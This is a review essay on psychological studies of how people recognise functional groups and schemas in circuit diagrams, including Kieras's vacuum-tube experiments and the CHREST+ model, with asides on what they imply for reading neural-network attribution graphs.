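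Trade schools teach troubleshooting, and Geiselman and colleagues note that students were less likely to have practised altering or completing circuits. The novices had probably learned the routine for finding a fault but may not have known enough about how each subcircuit behaves, especially when part of it fails. That would be structural and functional knowledge, which the researchers had judged less worth studying after the first year. They quote a 1979 review of military troubleshooting in which Bond and Towne similarly blamed poor results on technicians' mental maps of their equipment, which were often incomplete, vague or wrong, so that even well-chosen tests could not lead them to the fault.

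The novices may also have been unable to use their knowledge. *Using Functional Flow Diagrams to Enhance Technical Systems Understanding* describes a mental model as facts and procedures plus a control structure that lets a person apply them, for example by simulating a circuit in their head. Someone who can do this can imagine a particular part failing and check whether that would cause the symptoms. The four classes of protocol would not show how well anyone did this.

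### What the experts did first

Geiselman and colleagues also looked at what people said. The experts began by working out how the circuit operated, often without considering the problem they had to solve. They divided the circuit into sections and labelled the key parts, using the description that came with the problem. They traced the signal from one section to the next, noting what happened to it. The novices looked the circuit over in no particular order.

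After that, the experts made a plan with intermediate goals. Each time they added, removed or changed something, they traced the effect through the circuit before going on. Novices rarely checked their steps one at a time, and some never checked the finished solution.

In their plan for the next year's work, the authors say that novices seem to start on the problem too early. Their table supports this for only one of the three tasks, the "complete" task, where experts spent two and a half minutes longer on initial study. On the "fix" and "alter" tasks, the groups' initial study times were within a tenth of a minute of each other, so the difference must lie in how they used that time.

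These observations show more clearly how groups help when the diagram is in view. Tracing a signal through four sections is much quicker than tracing it through nine components, and a technician who has made a change can work out which sections it affects and leave the others alone. The reader can also regroup the parts when the problem changes. Geiselman and colleagues give the example of a car's electric fuel pump, which is part of both the electrical system and the fuel system. A mechanic with a flat battery would think of the pump as one more thing that draws current, while a mechanic with a stalled engine might group it with the fuel line. People in a recall test have no particular problem to solve, so they have no reason to prefer one grouping over another.

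The protocols can't show that dividing up the circuit made the experts successful. A person who knows what every part does will find it easy both to divide the circuit into sections and to repair it. The instructions may also have made everyone more methodical than usual, because they asked people to say why they were considering each step, and explaining oneself to an experimenter probably encourages planning.

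### Technicians with real equipment

Technicians in a workshop seem to do much less of this careful study. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, summarises an analysis of 40 protocols from electronics technicians that Rasmussen and Jensen published in 1974. Rasmussen was mainly interested in people who run power stations, but experienced plant operators said little about how they reached their conclusions and simply seemed to know what was going on. Technicians looking for a fault explained much more.

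Under normal workshop conditions, the technicians relied on general search routines. They took a reading, judged it right or wrong on its own, and moved quickly to the next. They used a sort of mental map of the routes signals typically take through electronic equipment to work out where it was convenient to measure and what values to expect. They needed only a rudimentary idea of how the particular device worked.

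When readings were risky or unpleasant to take, the technicians reasoned carefully from the information they already had and from how the device was built. Otherwise they kept to familiar routines, even when some thought would have led them to the fault sooner. Rasmussen explains that the routines save mental effort, and that technicians string them together out of habit, taking whichever step is easiest.

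This probably explains why Geiselman and colleagues' experts were so much more thorough. They had only a drawing and could not take readings, which is an extreme case of information being hard to get, so they had to work out what a change would do. When another measurement takes only a few seconds, it may make sense to take 20 of them without much thought.

The workshop technicians used functional groups more crudely than the experts with the drawings did. In a quick search, a technician treats a rectifier as the stretch between two measuring points and needs to know only what the meter should show at each end. Rasmussen also describes groups of readings. Values that usually occur together come to stand for a state of the whole system, such as "normal operation" or "power failure", and people use these states to locate faults. A skilled operator may recognise the state without considering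 the instruments one by one.

The quick method requires a technician to know, from a manual or long experience, what a reading should be. Interpretability researchers have no such reference values for the features in a language model. A feature may be strongly active on one prompt and inactive on another without either being a sign of a fault. Someone reading an attribution graph is therefore in much the same position as the experts in California, who had to understand the circuit before they could do anything with it. Functional groups would have to help with the harder job of understanding, for which a rough map of typical routes is not enough.

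The habits that Rasmussen describes work well on common faults but can mislead experts about rare ones, which is partly why he was concerned with plant accidents. An operator who has often traced strange readings to faulty instruments may assume the same cause when the plant really is failing.

### Teaching novices the experts' steps

Geiselman and colleagues planned to spend the third year testing whether novices would do better if they had to begin as the experts did. They had not yet run the experiment when they described it. They planned to divide first-year trade-school students into three groups, matched by a test of circuit knowledge, and give them the same circuits and tasks as before.

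One group would first answer questions that fit almost any circuit. What is the circuit for, and what are its inputs, outputs and controls? How does the signal get from input to output? Which parts act together as a unit, and where do these units meet? What happens to the output when the input or a control changes? A second group would answer similar questions written for the particular circuit. A third would work with the diagram without needing to understand it, for example by listing the parts or redrawing the layout. This would show whether familiarity with the diagram alone was enough.

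The researchers hoped that the general questions would work nearly as well as the specific ones, because a single set of guidelines is much easier to teach. They had used the same approach to develop guidelines for summarising military intelligence.

The general questions may not be enough. They prompt the student to look for groups such as a voltage divider, an amplifier or a counter, but a student who can't recognise a voltage divider won't find one by looking harder. The questions for a particular circuit could point it out. If only those questions helped, it would suggest that novices lack the vocabulary, and if both sets helped equally, that they mostly lack the habit of using it. The results of the fix task suggest that they lack the vocabulary, since the novices there already worked systematically and gained little from it.

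Even a clear success would not show that grouping was responsible. The students would also have learned to identify the circuit's purpose, trace the signal and imagine changes to the input, and any of these might have helped by itself.

The same problem is worse in longer training programmes. *Tutoring electronic troubleshooting in a simulated maintenance work environment* describes a trial in which human tutors taught apprentice technicians as a first test of a method intended for computer tutors. The developers had studied how experts and novices solved problems, and used the results to design a graded series of realistic faults. The apprentices practised a great deal, with help adapted to each of them, and their troubleshooting improved by a statistically significant amount.

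SHERLOCK, a computer tutor for US Air Force technicians, used similar methods. It simulated faults in the test equipment for aircraft electronics and gave trainees hints on request. Such a tutor teaches how the equipment works, where to measure and what to try next, all at once and with constant feedback. Someone who improves after weeks of this may have learned to see circuits in functional groups, or may just have learned which faults are common. To separate the two, an experiment would have to teach people only the groups, then give them circuits they had never seen.

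## Teaching standard subcircuits: Kieras's two experiments

The textbooks that the US Navy used to train technicians introduced simple circuits one at a time, each with a diagram and an explanation of how it works, and then combined them into larger ones. This approach assumes that a student who has learned the simple circuits will understand a larger circuit more easily than one who has not. Kieras (1991) tested this assumption in *Human Learning of Schemas from Explanations in Practical Electronics*.

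Most of the evidence for schemas came from experiments on memory and classification, and Kieras knew of few studies in which a schema had saved people time while they were taking in something new. The recall experiments at Bell Laboratories don't show this either, and training programmes such as SHERLOCK teach too much else at once to isolate the effect of schemas. Kieras taught students a handful of subcircuits in an hour or two and then gave them larger circuits they had not seen before.

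Kieras used vacuum-tube circuits because textbooks explained them thoroughly and even technically minded students no longer knew them. All the circuits ran on direct current, so the students did not have to think about capacitors or alternating signals.

### One amplifier feeding another

The most important component is the triode, a vacuum tube with three terminals called the cathode, the grid and the plate. Current flows between the cathode and the plate, and raising the voltage on the grid lowers the tube's resistance to that current.

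A cathode-bias amplifier consists of a triode and two resistors. One resistor joins the plate to the power supply, and the other joins the cathode to ground. The input goes to the grid, and the output comes from the plate. If we ignore the cathode resistor, which is usually small, the plate voltage is

*V*(plate) = *V*(supply) × *R*(tube) / (*R*(plate resistor) + *R*(tube)).

Suppose the supply is 300 volts and the tube and the plate resistor each have a resistance of 100,000 ohms. The plate is then at 150 volts. If a slightly higher grid voltage lowers the tube's resistance to 90,000 ohms, the plate drops to about 142 volts. The output therefore moves in the opposite direction to the input, and it changes by more than the input does, so the circuit amplifies.

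In a two-stage amplifier, the plate of the first triode, T1, connects to the grid of the second, T2. What happens to the output when the input voltage rises? A student who knows only how the components behave has to work through five steps, while one who knows the amplifier schema needs three:

| Step | Reasoning from the components | Reasoning with the amplifier schema |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1's resistance falls | The first amplifier's output voltage falls |
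| 2 | T1's plate voltage falls | The second amplifier's input voltage falls |
| 3 | T2's grid voltage falls | The second amplifier's output voltage rises |
| 4 | T2's resistance rises | |
| 5 | T2's plate voltage, which is the output, rises | |

Each stage takes two steps without the schema and one with it, and connecting the stages takes one step either way. A chain of *k* amplifiers would therefore take 3*k* − 1 steps from the components and 2*k* − 1 with the schema. The schema saves two of the five steps here, and in longer chains the saving falls toward a third of the steps.

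That is a small saving for the effort of learning a new subcircuit, and Kieras gives it as one reason to expect only a mild benefit. A schema that replaces *m* steps with one saves *m* − 1 steps, so larger subcircuits should help more. The same arithmetic would apply to motifs in a neural network, so learning to recognise one that stands for only two steps would save little time in reading a graph.

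### A program that learns from explanations

Before anyone tested students, John Mayer, a computer scientist who worked with Kieras, wrote a program that learned schemas from textbook explanations. The program could not read a textbook, so Mayer translated the diagram and the text by hand into simple statements about parts, connections and events.

The program treated an explanation as a proof with steps missing. A textbook might state that the input rises, that the voltage on T1's plate falls and that the output rises, and leave the reader to work out why. The program started from the first event and applied all its rules about electricity and components to derive what followed. It then applied the rules again to each result until it reached the next event in the text. Each round counted as one cycle.

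After reaching the last event, the program stored its results as a schema with two rules, one for recognising the arrangement of components and one for predicting the circuit's behaviour. When the same arrangement turned up inside a larger circuit, the second rule supplied the whole chain of events at once.

The program first learned four building blocks: a basic triode amplifier, a cathode-bias amplifier, a regulator tube circuit that holds a voltage steady, and a series controller, in which a tube adjusts how much voltage reaches the load. Mayer then gave it four target circuits, which were a two-stage amplifier, a voltmeter, a basic voltage regulator and a more elaborate "stabilized" regulator. The program needed fewer cycles on three of them than it did without the building blocks. The voltmeter took no cycles either way, because its explanation compares two steady states, which the program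 checked with a separate set of rules.

Mayer found that recognising schemas could use more processor time than the schemas saved, even when the program took fewer cycles. Kieras still preferred to count cycles, because psychological models of this type usually assume that a person checks all the rules they know at the same time. On that assumption, checking extra rules takes no extra time, so the program's advantage in cycles leaves out any effort a student would spend spotting the subcircuits.

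### The first experiment

Kieras and Mayer described the project briefly in *Explanation-Based Knowledge Acquisition of Electronics*, when the human experiments were starting. They asked whether people show the same savings as the program, and how much it matters whether someone points out the subcircuits to them.

In the first experiment, Kieras randomly assigned 54 engineering students who had taken physics but no electronics course to three groups of 18. All the students began with an introduction to electricity and components. One group then went straight to the four target circuits, while the second studied the four building blocks first. The third group also studied the building blocks first, and read a description with each target circuit of which parts formed which building block.

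After each circuit, the students answered multiple-choice questions. Anyone who made a mistake went back to the explanation and then tried again.

Average first-reading times were in the expected order, with the third group fastest, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. Even a comparison of the first and third groups alone gave *p* = .15, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 15% of the time if the building blocks had no effect. When Kieras added rereading time, the same comparison just missed the usual 5% level (*p* = .052). The clearest result was that students who had studied the building blocks needed fewer tries to get a question right, and those who also had the descriptions needed fewest (*p* = .04).

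The reduction in wrong attempts came from the voltmeter and the stabilized regulator. For the two-stage amplifier, students could find the answers in the text without reasoning about the circuit. The basic regulator had only three questions. One was about a variable resistor that the students had met only at the beginning of the session, and another required no knowledge of the building blocks.

Kieras also compared the students with the program. For the first and third groups, the best-fitting line was

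reading time in seconds = 59.5 + 8.7 × cycles.

So if a schema saves the program four cycles, a student should save about 35 seconds. The line accounted for 79% of the variation in average total reading time.

This fit is weaker support for the program as a model of human learning than it looks, because there were only eight points, two for each circuit. Long explanations take both students and programs longer than short ones, so a good fit could arise from the differences between circuits even if schemas saved the students no time. The savings provide only three useful comparisons, because the program takes zero cycles on the voltmeter with or without the building blocks. It therefore predicts no benefit on the voltmeter, which was one of the two circuits where the building blocks most clearly reduced students' wrong attempts. The line also uses total reading time, which is odd because Kieras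 considered the first reading the closest match to what the program did.

Another result suggests that students carried schemas over from one circuit to the next. They studied the basic regulator just before the stabilized regulator, and they read the explanation of the second much faster. The program also reused what it had learned from the basic regulator. But every student saw the circuits in the same order, so general practice could also explain the faster reading.

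Practice confounds the whole experiment, because the students who learned the building blocks had worked through four more circuits than the others by the time they reached the targets. Kieras accepted this deliberately, to see first whether any effect would appear.

### The second experiment

In the second experiment, 30 new students in two groups of 15 all studied small circuits before the targets, so that both groups had equal practice. One group studied the building blocks from the first experiment, while the other studied circuits that do not occur inside the targets, such as a neon indicator and a relay driver.

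Kieras also rewrote the materials to give schemas the best chance to help. He replaced the two regulators with an adjustable regulator and a bistable circuit, which has two stable states and can switch between them. Every target circuit now consisted entirely of the building blocks, and the explanations followed the signal only from one block's output to the next block's input. All the questions were about whether one voltage would increase, decrease or stay the same if another changed. Students could read each explanation only once and had one attempt at each question, so they could no longer keep guessing until they were right.

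Learning relevant building blocks made no difference to how many questions the students answered correctly, and both groups did badly. Forty per cent of the students got at least two thirds of the questions wrong, which is about the score expected from guessing among the three answers. They should have done better than that, because "stays the same" was often easy to rule out.

This casts doubt on the clearest result of the first experiment. The students with building blocks may have made fewer wrong attempts because they had practiced more. The comparison isn't exact, since Kieras also changed the questions and the rules for answering them.

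The students with relevant building blocks answered faster on three of the four circuits, but not on the bistable circuit. Across all four, the average difference was not statistically significant (*p* > .1), but without the bistable circuit it was (*p* = .036). Kieras suggests that the drawing of this circuit was so complicated that students could not see the building blocks in it, even with a description to help them. That is plausible, but Kieras left the circuit out after seeing the results, so the lower *p*-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

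The control group's "irrelevant" circuits may also have taught the students something useful. One was a cathode follower, another type of triode amplifier, so these students had some practice in working out how a change at the grid affects the rest of a circuit. They lacked only knowledge of the particular arrangements in the target circuits.

### Circuits that do not divide cleanly

Kieras called the benefit of learning schemas "surprisingly mild" and looked for reasons in the materials. Schemas should help most when a reader can replace each subcircuit with a black box and reason only about the boxes.

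The basic regulator from the first experiment allows this. It consists of a voltage divider, an amplifier and a series controller. If the output voltage drops, the divider passes part of the drop to the amplifier. The amplifier reverses the change, so its output rises, which makes the series controller let more voltage through. The regulator's output voltage then returns to its earlier level. A reader can follow this explanation without knowing what a triode is.

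The stabilized regulator is harder to divide into standard subcircuits. One of its triodes looks like part of a cathode-bias amplifier, but a voltage regulator tube takes the place of the usual cathode resistor. That tube also forms a regulator tube circuit with another resistor, so it belongs to two subcircuits. The description that students received in the first experiment got around this problem with the statement that the tube served as the cathode resistor.

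But circuits that didn't divide cleanly can't be the main reason the benefit was mild. In the first experiment, the building blocks clearly helped with the stabilized regulator but not with the basic one. In the second, every circuit divided cleanly, and accuracy still did not improve.

Mayer's program shows another way to handle an incomplete match. Its rule for the cathode-bias amplifier required only the triode and the plate resistor, because the explanation it learned from didn't mention the cathode resistor. Kieras thought in retrospect that a schema should include every component in the textbook's drawing. But the looser rule has the advantage here of also accepting the odd amplifier in the stabilized regulator. Its drawback is that it may accept arrangements that do a different job. Anyone who wants to define motifs in a neural network also has to choose how strict to make the rules,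 and would probably meet awkward cases more often, because nobody assembled the network from standard parts.

Questions about the inside of a box are a separate difficulty. In the first experiment, the explanation of the two-stage amplifier included T1's resistance going down and T2's going up. These are steps 1 and 4 in the left-hand column of the table above and have no counterpart in the right-hand column. A student who knew the amplifier only as a black box would have to work out what happens inside it to follow the text. Similarly, a student could answer "what happens to T2's grid voltage?" directly from the schema, but not "what happens to T2's resistance?"

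The second experiment removed such questions, but they are common in real work on circuits. A technician who has traced a fault to the regulator still has to find out which part has failed. Mayer's program could still reason about individual components because its schemas kept all the internal events. Such schemas may be a better model for teaching than pure black boxes. The learner could reason directly from input to output, and still work through the internal events when a question required it.

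### The cost of recognising a subcircuit

Before a student can use a schema, they have to notice that it applies. In the second experiment, each circuit began with an introductory screen that showed the diagram and the description. On most of the circuits, students with relevant building blocks spent longer on this screen than students without them. The difference varied significantly from circuit to circuit, and its average was not significant across all 30 students. When Kieras excluded the students who had answered worst, leaving 18, the average times were 86 seconds with relevant building blocks and 65 seconds without (*p* = .037).

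Kieras compares this with the processor time that Mayer's program used to recognise schemas. But the two groups also read different descriptions. For the two-stage amplifier, one group read that T1, R1 and R3 formed one amplifier and T2, R2 and R4 another. To understand this, a student had to find six components in the diagram. The other group read that the circuit was rarely used and that a similar one worked well with transistors, which a student could understand without looking at the diagram. Students may have spent some of the extra 21 seconds finding labels.

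Recognizing a subcircuit can take a computer a lot of computation because the same parts could fit together in many ways. A cathode-bias amplifier needs a triode, a plate resistor and a cathode resistor. The two-stage amplifier contains two triodes and four resistors, so there are 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 ways to fill the three roles, and two of them are right. With ten triodes and twenty resistors, there would be 10 × 20 × 19 = 3,800 ways.

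In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured how much this can matter in Soar, a program intended as a basis for general intelligence. Soar learns by storing the results of its own problem solving as new rules. These rules are called chunks, although they are closer to Mayer's schemas than to a chess player's groups of pieces. On eight test tasks, learned chunks cut the number of steps by a factor of five to 14. On four of them, the total time spent matching rules did not fall. In the worst case, a magic-square puzzle, Soar needed less than a sixth as many steps but took four times as long.

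Tambe and colleagues knew of only these four cases among several dozen tasks, and on a set of syllogisms chunks made Soar ten times faster. The slow chunks were slow because their conditions could match the situation in a very large number of combinations, which Soar had to search through, and not because there were many chunks or many conditions in each. Tambe and colleagues solved the problem by restricting the language in which Soar could describe a task, so that no chunk could require a long search.

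People reading a schematic can avoid most of the search by starting at a triode's plate and following the wire to the only resistor it could be, or by relying on layout. *A Theory of Plans for Electronic Circuits* describes a project to build both methods into a program that would recognise a circuit by comparing it with a library of schemas. The program would use the connections and the geometry of the drawing to suggest a match, then confirm it by working out whether the circuit would behave as the schema predicts.

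Practice should further reduce the effort of recognition. A technician with decades of experience probably sees an amplifier without trying, whereas the students had met their first one within the past hour or so. Their extra study time is therefore a poor guide to how much effort recognition takes an expert, though it better indicates how much a researcher would need in the first days of using a new vocabulary.

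### Stopping at the answer

The main effect in the second experiment was on students' answer times, so Kieras built a model of how they answered. The model contained rules for the behaviour of components, much like the steps in the left-hand column of the table. To represent students who had been taught the relevant building blocks, Kieras switched on further rules that recognised subcircuits and went directly from their inputs to their outputs. Unlike Mayer's program, the model treated recognised subcircuits as true black boxes, because its component rules no longer applied to the parts inside.

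The terminating version of the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. The exhaustive version gave the answer only after the change had spread through the entire circuit.

Suppose the question is how T1's plate voltage changes when the input rises. By the simplified count in the table, the terminating model needs two steps without the schema and one with it, so the schema halves the number of steps. The exhaustive model always continues to the output, so it needs five steps without the schema and three with it. In a circuit with more branches, it would spend a larger share of its time on changes irrelevant to the question. Kieras therefore expected a large benefit from schemas if students worked like the terminating model and a mild one if they worked like the exhaustive model.

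To compare the two, Kieras used 19 average answer times, leaving out wrong answers and any question on which the students had done no better than chance. The terminating model accounted for 2% of the variation in these times. The exhaustive model accounted for 34%, with the equation

answer time in seconds = 5.38 + 0.63 × cycles.

The students seem to have kept reasoning after they had the answer, perhaps because they were too unsure of themselves to stop. In some circuits, continuing is also the right thing to do. When the load on a regulator increases, for example, the output voltage starts to fall, but the circuit then brings it back up, so a student who stopped at the fall would give the wrong answer.

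The evidence for the exhaustive model is still thin. The model explains 34% of the variation, but with only 19 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 67%. The estimate of 0.63 seconds per cycle is also strangely long, since simple rules in other models of this type take 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. Kieras suggests that this is because the model updates every point in the circuit at once, while people trace the change from one point to the next.

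Neither version's count includes the time needed to recognise the subcircuits, because recognition happens before the count begins. At 0.63 seconds per cycle, the schemas would have to save about 33 cycles across all the questions on a circuit to make up for 21 extra seconds of study. Few questions about such small circuits depend on the schemas, so the students may have saved no time overall.

If the exhaustive model is roughly right, a reader who can name every subcircuit but still follows every branch benefits less from the vocabulary than one who can also tell which branches matter to the question. The students had no training in telling which branches matter.

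### An hour or two of training

The students covered electricity, components, the small circuits and the targets in one or two hours, whereas the electronics course Kieras drew on runs to about 600 pages, with a similar amount on basic electricity before it. In the second experiment, students had to answer every question on a building block correctly before moving on, but they could repeat the questions as often as necessary, so some may have passed without understanding much.

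Other research on teaching the parts first has produced better results. In *Pre-training Principle*, the psychologist Richard Mayer (not the Mayer who wrote the program) reviews five tests in which people learned the names and characteristics of a system's key parts before a multimedia lesson on how it works. For example, people learned about the piston, the brake tube and the wheel cylinders before a lesson on car brakes. In all five tests, people with this training did better at solving new problems than those without it. The median difference between the groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations.

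But all of Kieras's students had this kind of preparation, since they learned about resistors and triodes before studying any circuit. The experiments tested the further benefit of learning how parts combine into subcircuits. The brake lesson also ran at a fixed, fast pace, while Kieras's students could look at the diagram for as long as they liked and so had less need of help with remembering it.

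The order of teaching may matter more for some people than for others. In *Assimilating complex information*, Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002) first gave learners the elements of a complex topic one at a time, then all together. A control group received everything together both times. Across four experiments, starting with the separate elements helped only certain groups of learners.

Kieras's effects were not tiny compared with Richard Mayer's figure. In the first experiment, the difference in total reading time between the first and third groups works out at about 0.67 standard deviations. In the second, the difference in answer times is about 0.80 standard deviations if the bistable circuit is left out. But samples this small give very imprecise estimates. An experiment with 15 students per group would miss a true effect of 0.85 standard deviations about four times in ten. The lack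 of any gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that building blocks never improve understanding, particularly as many of the students were close to guessing.

Kieras concluded that the difficulties of running such experiments remained unsolved. Realistic circuits of a suitable size are scarce, and so are students who are able and willing to study them. Asking more questions about each circuit would not help, because the students would soon memorise the few possible answers. In both experiments, the questions covered only how a working circuit responds to a change, whereas the Navy's trainees were preparing for a job finding faults.

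## How circuit patterns are learned and tied to solution steps

Kieras chose the subcircuits his students would learn and explained each one. People also learn to recognize groups of parts that nobody has pointed out, by working through many problems. Lane, Cheng and Gobet (2001) studied this kind of learning in *Learning Perceptual Chunks for Problem Decomposition*, using circuits of only a battery and resistors.

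### Circuits as boxes

The task was to turn each schematic into an AVOW diagram (for amps, volts, ohms and watts), in which every resistor becomes a rectangular box. The box's height is the voltage across the resistor, and its width is the current through it. Resistance is voltage divided by current, so it equals the slope of the box's diagonal. Power is voltage times current, so it equals the box's area. Boxes for resistors in series are stacked, and boxes for resistors in parallel go side by side. All the boxes together must fill a rectangle without gaps or overlaps.

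In Lane and colleagues' first example, a 12-volt battery feeds three 1-ohm resistors. Resistor A is in series with the parallel pair B and C. The task is to find the current that the battery supplies.

Because each resistance is 1 ohm, every box is a square. If the squares for B and C have sides of length *w*, together they are 2*w* wide. A's box must be as wide as the two together, and since it is a square, it is also 2*w* high. The whole diagram is then 3*w* high and 2*w* wide. Its height represents 12 volts, so *w* is 4, the width is 8, and the battery supplies 8 amps. The usual formulas give the same answer, since B and C together have a resistance of 0.5 ohms, the whole circuit has 1.5 ohms, and 12 / 1.5 = 8.

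People draw such diagrams in different ways. In *Problem Solving with Diagrams*, Lane and colleagues describe three people who worked on a circuit like this one. One drew three squares in turn. Another drew the three diagonals first, then filled in the sides. The third started with a vertical line for the 12 volts across the whole circuit, then added one line for a current and one for a resistance, which together determined the rest of the diagram. This person seems to have pictured the finished diagram before drawing any of the boxes.

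### How CHREST+ learns a chunk

Lane and colleagues built CHREST+ to explain how people come to see several resistors as one unit. It extends a program that simulates chess players' memory. CHREST+ has a simulated eye that takes in a small part of a drawing at a time. Its long-term memory is a discrimination network, a branching set of tests with a chunk stored at each node. To recognise a pattern, the program starts at the root and follows the branches whose tests the pattern passes until it can go no further.

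If the program finds a chunk there that matches the pattern, it adds more of the pattern's details to that chunk, which is called familiarisation. If the chunk conflicts with the pattern, the program adds a new branch with a test for the difference and an empty node at the end, which is called discrimination.

Suppose the program already has a chunk for two resistors in parallel and is given the three-resistor circuit from the example. Its tests lead to the chunk for the parallel pair, but the extra resistor doesn't fit. The program adds a branch that tests for a single resistor. When it processes the circuit again, it follows this branch to the empty node and starts to fill it in, so it needs more than one pass to learn the new chunk.

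*Predicting Perceptual Chunks with a Computational Model of Problem Solving with Diagrams* (Lane, Gobet and Cheng, 2000) describes how the program then uses its chunks. After each practice problem, the program receives the correct box diagram. If its four-place short-term memory holds both a chunk for the circuit and a chunk for the boxes at once, it joins them with an equivalence link. Given a new circuit, it combines the input from successive glances as long as the result is familiar. It then follows the link from the resulting chunk, draws the boxes and starts on the next part of the circuit. If the chunk has no link, the program falls back on a smaller chunk nearer the root, such as the parallel pair, and draws only that much. The program does not learn how to fit the boxes together, because those rules were written by hand.

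Following a single path through the tests also means that recognition takes little computation. Soar compares all its rules with the situation at once, which led to the computation-heavy searches that Tambe and colleagues measured.

### Four chunks in nine resistors

Six people took part in the experiment, two of whom had studied physics to A level, the British school-leaving exam. After 15 minutes of training, the participants drew box diagrams for 30 circuits of increasing difficulty, with up to 12 resistors, and saw the correct diagram after each attempt. Lane and colleagues gave CHREST+ the same sequence and compared its solution with the participants' on one circuit of nine resistors. This circuit came just before four circuits of less familiar types.

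By then, the program had learned 72 chunks, 42 for circuits and 30 for box diagrams, but only 11 links between the two kinds. It could therefore recognise about four times as many circuit patterns as it could translate directly into boxes. A reader may likewise recognise many patterns but find only a few of them helpful.

CHREST+ divided the nine resistors into four chunks. If the participants did the same, each of them should have paused before starting each chunk, giving 24 predicted boundaries. Lane and colleagues found a clear pause at 17 of these boundaries. Another two coincided with the start of the drawing, and the remaining five had no pause. The researchers count 19 of the 24 as matches, but the two at the start are weak evidence because people pause before they begin anyway.

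The match is still much better than chance. Of the participants' 104 drawing actions, 29 followed a pause that stood out from its neighbours. Seventeen of the other 22 boundaries fell on such a pause, compared with about six expected if the pauses were unrelated to the program's chunks. However, Lane and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a pause, so they had some freedom in deciding which pauses to count.

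The participants may not have learned these groups, since the drawing itself might suggest them to anyone who looks at it. Lane and colleagues answer this with the program, whose chunks depend on what it has practised. After training on only a single resistor, it divides the same circuit into nine parts, but after a more extensive series of practice circuits, it divides it into just two. The order of the examples can also change the network, because each new branch is added to the existing ones.

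But all six people practised on the same sequence, so the experiment shows only that the program's chunks vary with training and that people's pauses fit one version of the program. To show that people's chunks also vary with training, a second group would have to practise on different circuits and then pause in different places. One participant drew two of the predicted chunks without pausing between them. Lane and colleagues attribute such cases to planning ahead, but this person may instead have learned the two as one larger chunk, as the program can.

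If people learn like CHREST+, interpretability researchers who trained on different attribution graphs might divide a new graph differently, and each division would seem natural to the person who made it. To share a vocabulary, they would then need to learn from shared examples as well as agree on names.

### The steps that geometry experts skip

An equivalence link supplies a ready-made piece of the solution, while a familiar pattern in geometry can supply more flexible knowledge of which conclusions follow from which facts. Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, analysed 12 think-aloud protocols from five skilled people searching for proofs. Two were graduate students in mathematics, two were psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and one was a high school geometry teacher.

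In one problem, a line runs from corner B of triangle ABC to a point D on the opposite side. Angle ADB is a right angle, and BD cuts the angle at B in half. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. One of the experts read the first fact, marked BD and AC as perpendicular, read the second fact and said the proof was done. This took 13 seconds, and the expert had not yet looked at the goal. The expert had planned the proof in two steps, although a full proof has seven.

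Koedinger and Anderson explain this with schemas for common figures, which they call diagram configurations. The schema for two triangles with a shared side lists five facts about their parts: two pairs of equal sides and three pairs of equal angles. It also lists six combinations of two facts, each enough to prove that the triangles are congruent, meaning identical in shape and size. An expert who knows that one of these combinations holds can infer all the other facts at once. In this problem, the equal angles at B and at D are enough for the expert to infer that AD equals DC, along with the remaining facts.

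Koedinger and Anderson put these schemas into a program, DC, that first finds the familiar figures in a diagram and then looks for a proof among them. For one of the harder problems, they estimated that a systematic search through the textbook rules would visit over a million states before finding the shortest proof. A search through DC's schemas would visit at most eight. This comparison overstates DC's advantage because the eight states leave out the work of finding the figures, which Koedinger and Anderson acknowledge is where most of the problem-solving happens. Kieras's count of reasoning cycles also left out recognition.

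DC also makes predictions about what experts will say as they plan. They should mention conclusions about a whole figure, such as "these triangles are congruent", and skip most of the facts about its parts. The 12 final proofs contained 97 steps:

| | Model predicts a mention | Model predicts a skip |
|---|---|---|
| Expert mentioned the step | 29 | 3 |
| Expert skipped the step | 14 | 51 |

The model correctly predicted 80 steps, or 82%. Always predicting a skip would have been correct for 65, so the schemas improve the predictions, though by less than the 82% might suggest. Eight of the protocols came from one person, and Koedinger and Anderson had based the model on verbal reports like these, so a new group of experts would provide a stricter test.

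In Soar and several similar theories, people form such schemas by merging steps they often take one after another. Mayer's program also made its schemas by storing a chain of reasoning. Koedinger and Anderson think that geometry experts instead learned theirs from the figures themselves. If the experts had merged small steps, they should have been able to unpack them again, but they couldn't always immediately fill in the steps they had skipped. Merging should also produce many different partial shortcuts, but the experts tended to skip the same kinds of step.

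The argument about unpacking is not conclusive. Koedinger and Anderson see no reason why experts would forget the small steps, since they still need them to write out a proof. This holds for a geometry teacher, but a psychology researcher may not have written out a proof in years. Koedinger and Anderson also have no detailed account of how people learn from the figures, and offer their model partly as a challenge to other theorists to provide one.

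*Abstract planning and perceptual chunks* (1990) describes the model more fully and suggests that the same schemas could help explain why experts remember the state of a problem better than novices do. On this view, experts use the same knowledge to remember a diagram in chunks and to reason about it quickly.

For a motif in a neural network to let a researcher skip steps like this, the researcher would need to know which observations are enough to infer the rest, as well as the motif's name. The experts' rapid plans were always correct because inferences in geometry are guaranteed, but a researcher working with an attribution graph would have to check some of the skipped steps.

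### Patterns that suggest moves

Chess players' chunks are less closely tied to solutions. Chase and Simon proposed that a familiar pattern brings to mind a plausible move, which the player then examines by looking ahead. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that this understated the role of looking ahead. In a 1982 experiment he ran with R. I. Reynolds, stronger players recalled random positions no better than weaker players did, but they searched those positions more effectively for the best move, an advantage that familiar patterns could hardly explain.

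Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine. A random position may become familiar after a few moves, and a memory test on the starting position would miss this. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters can credit almost any good move to a pattern that nobody else can observe.

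They also cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma. When players could win a position either in a few unusual moves or through a longer but stereotyped sequence, they tended to choose the longer one. This is good evidence that patterns guide the search, but it also shows that patterns can lead people to follow a familiar routine when something better is available, as Rasmussen's technicians and plant operators did.

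### Fifty thousand chunks

CHREST+ needed only 72 chunks for its resistor circuits. Psychologists often put the number for chess masters at 50,000, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows, but nobody has counted the chunks in a master's memory. In 1973, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that reconstructed chess positions from stored patterns. They extrapolated from its results and estimated that it would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to do as well as a master. Gobet gives the same range.

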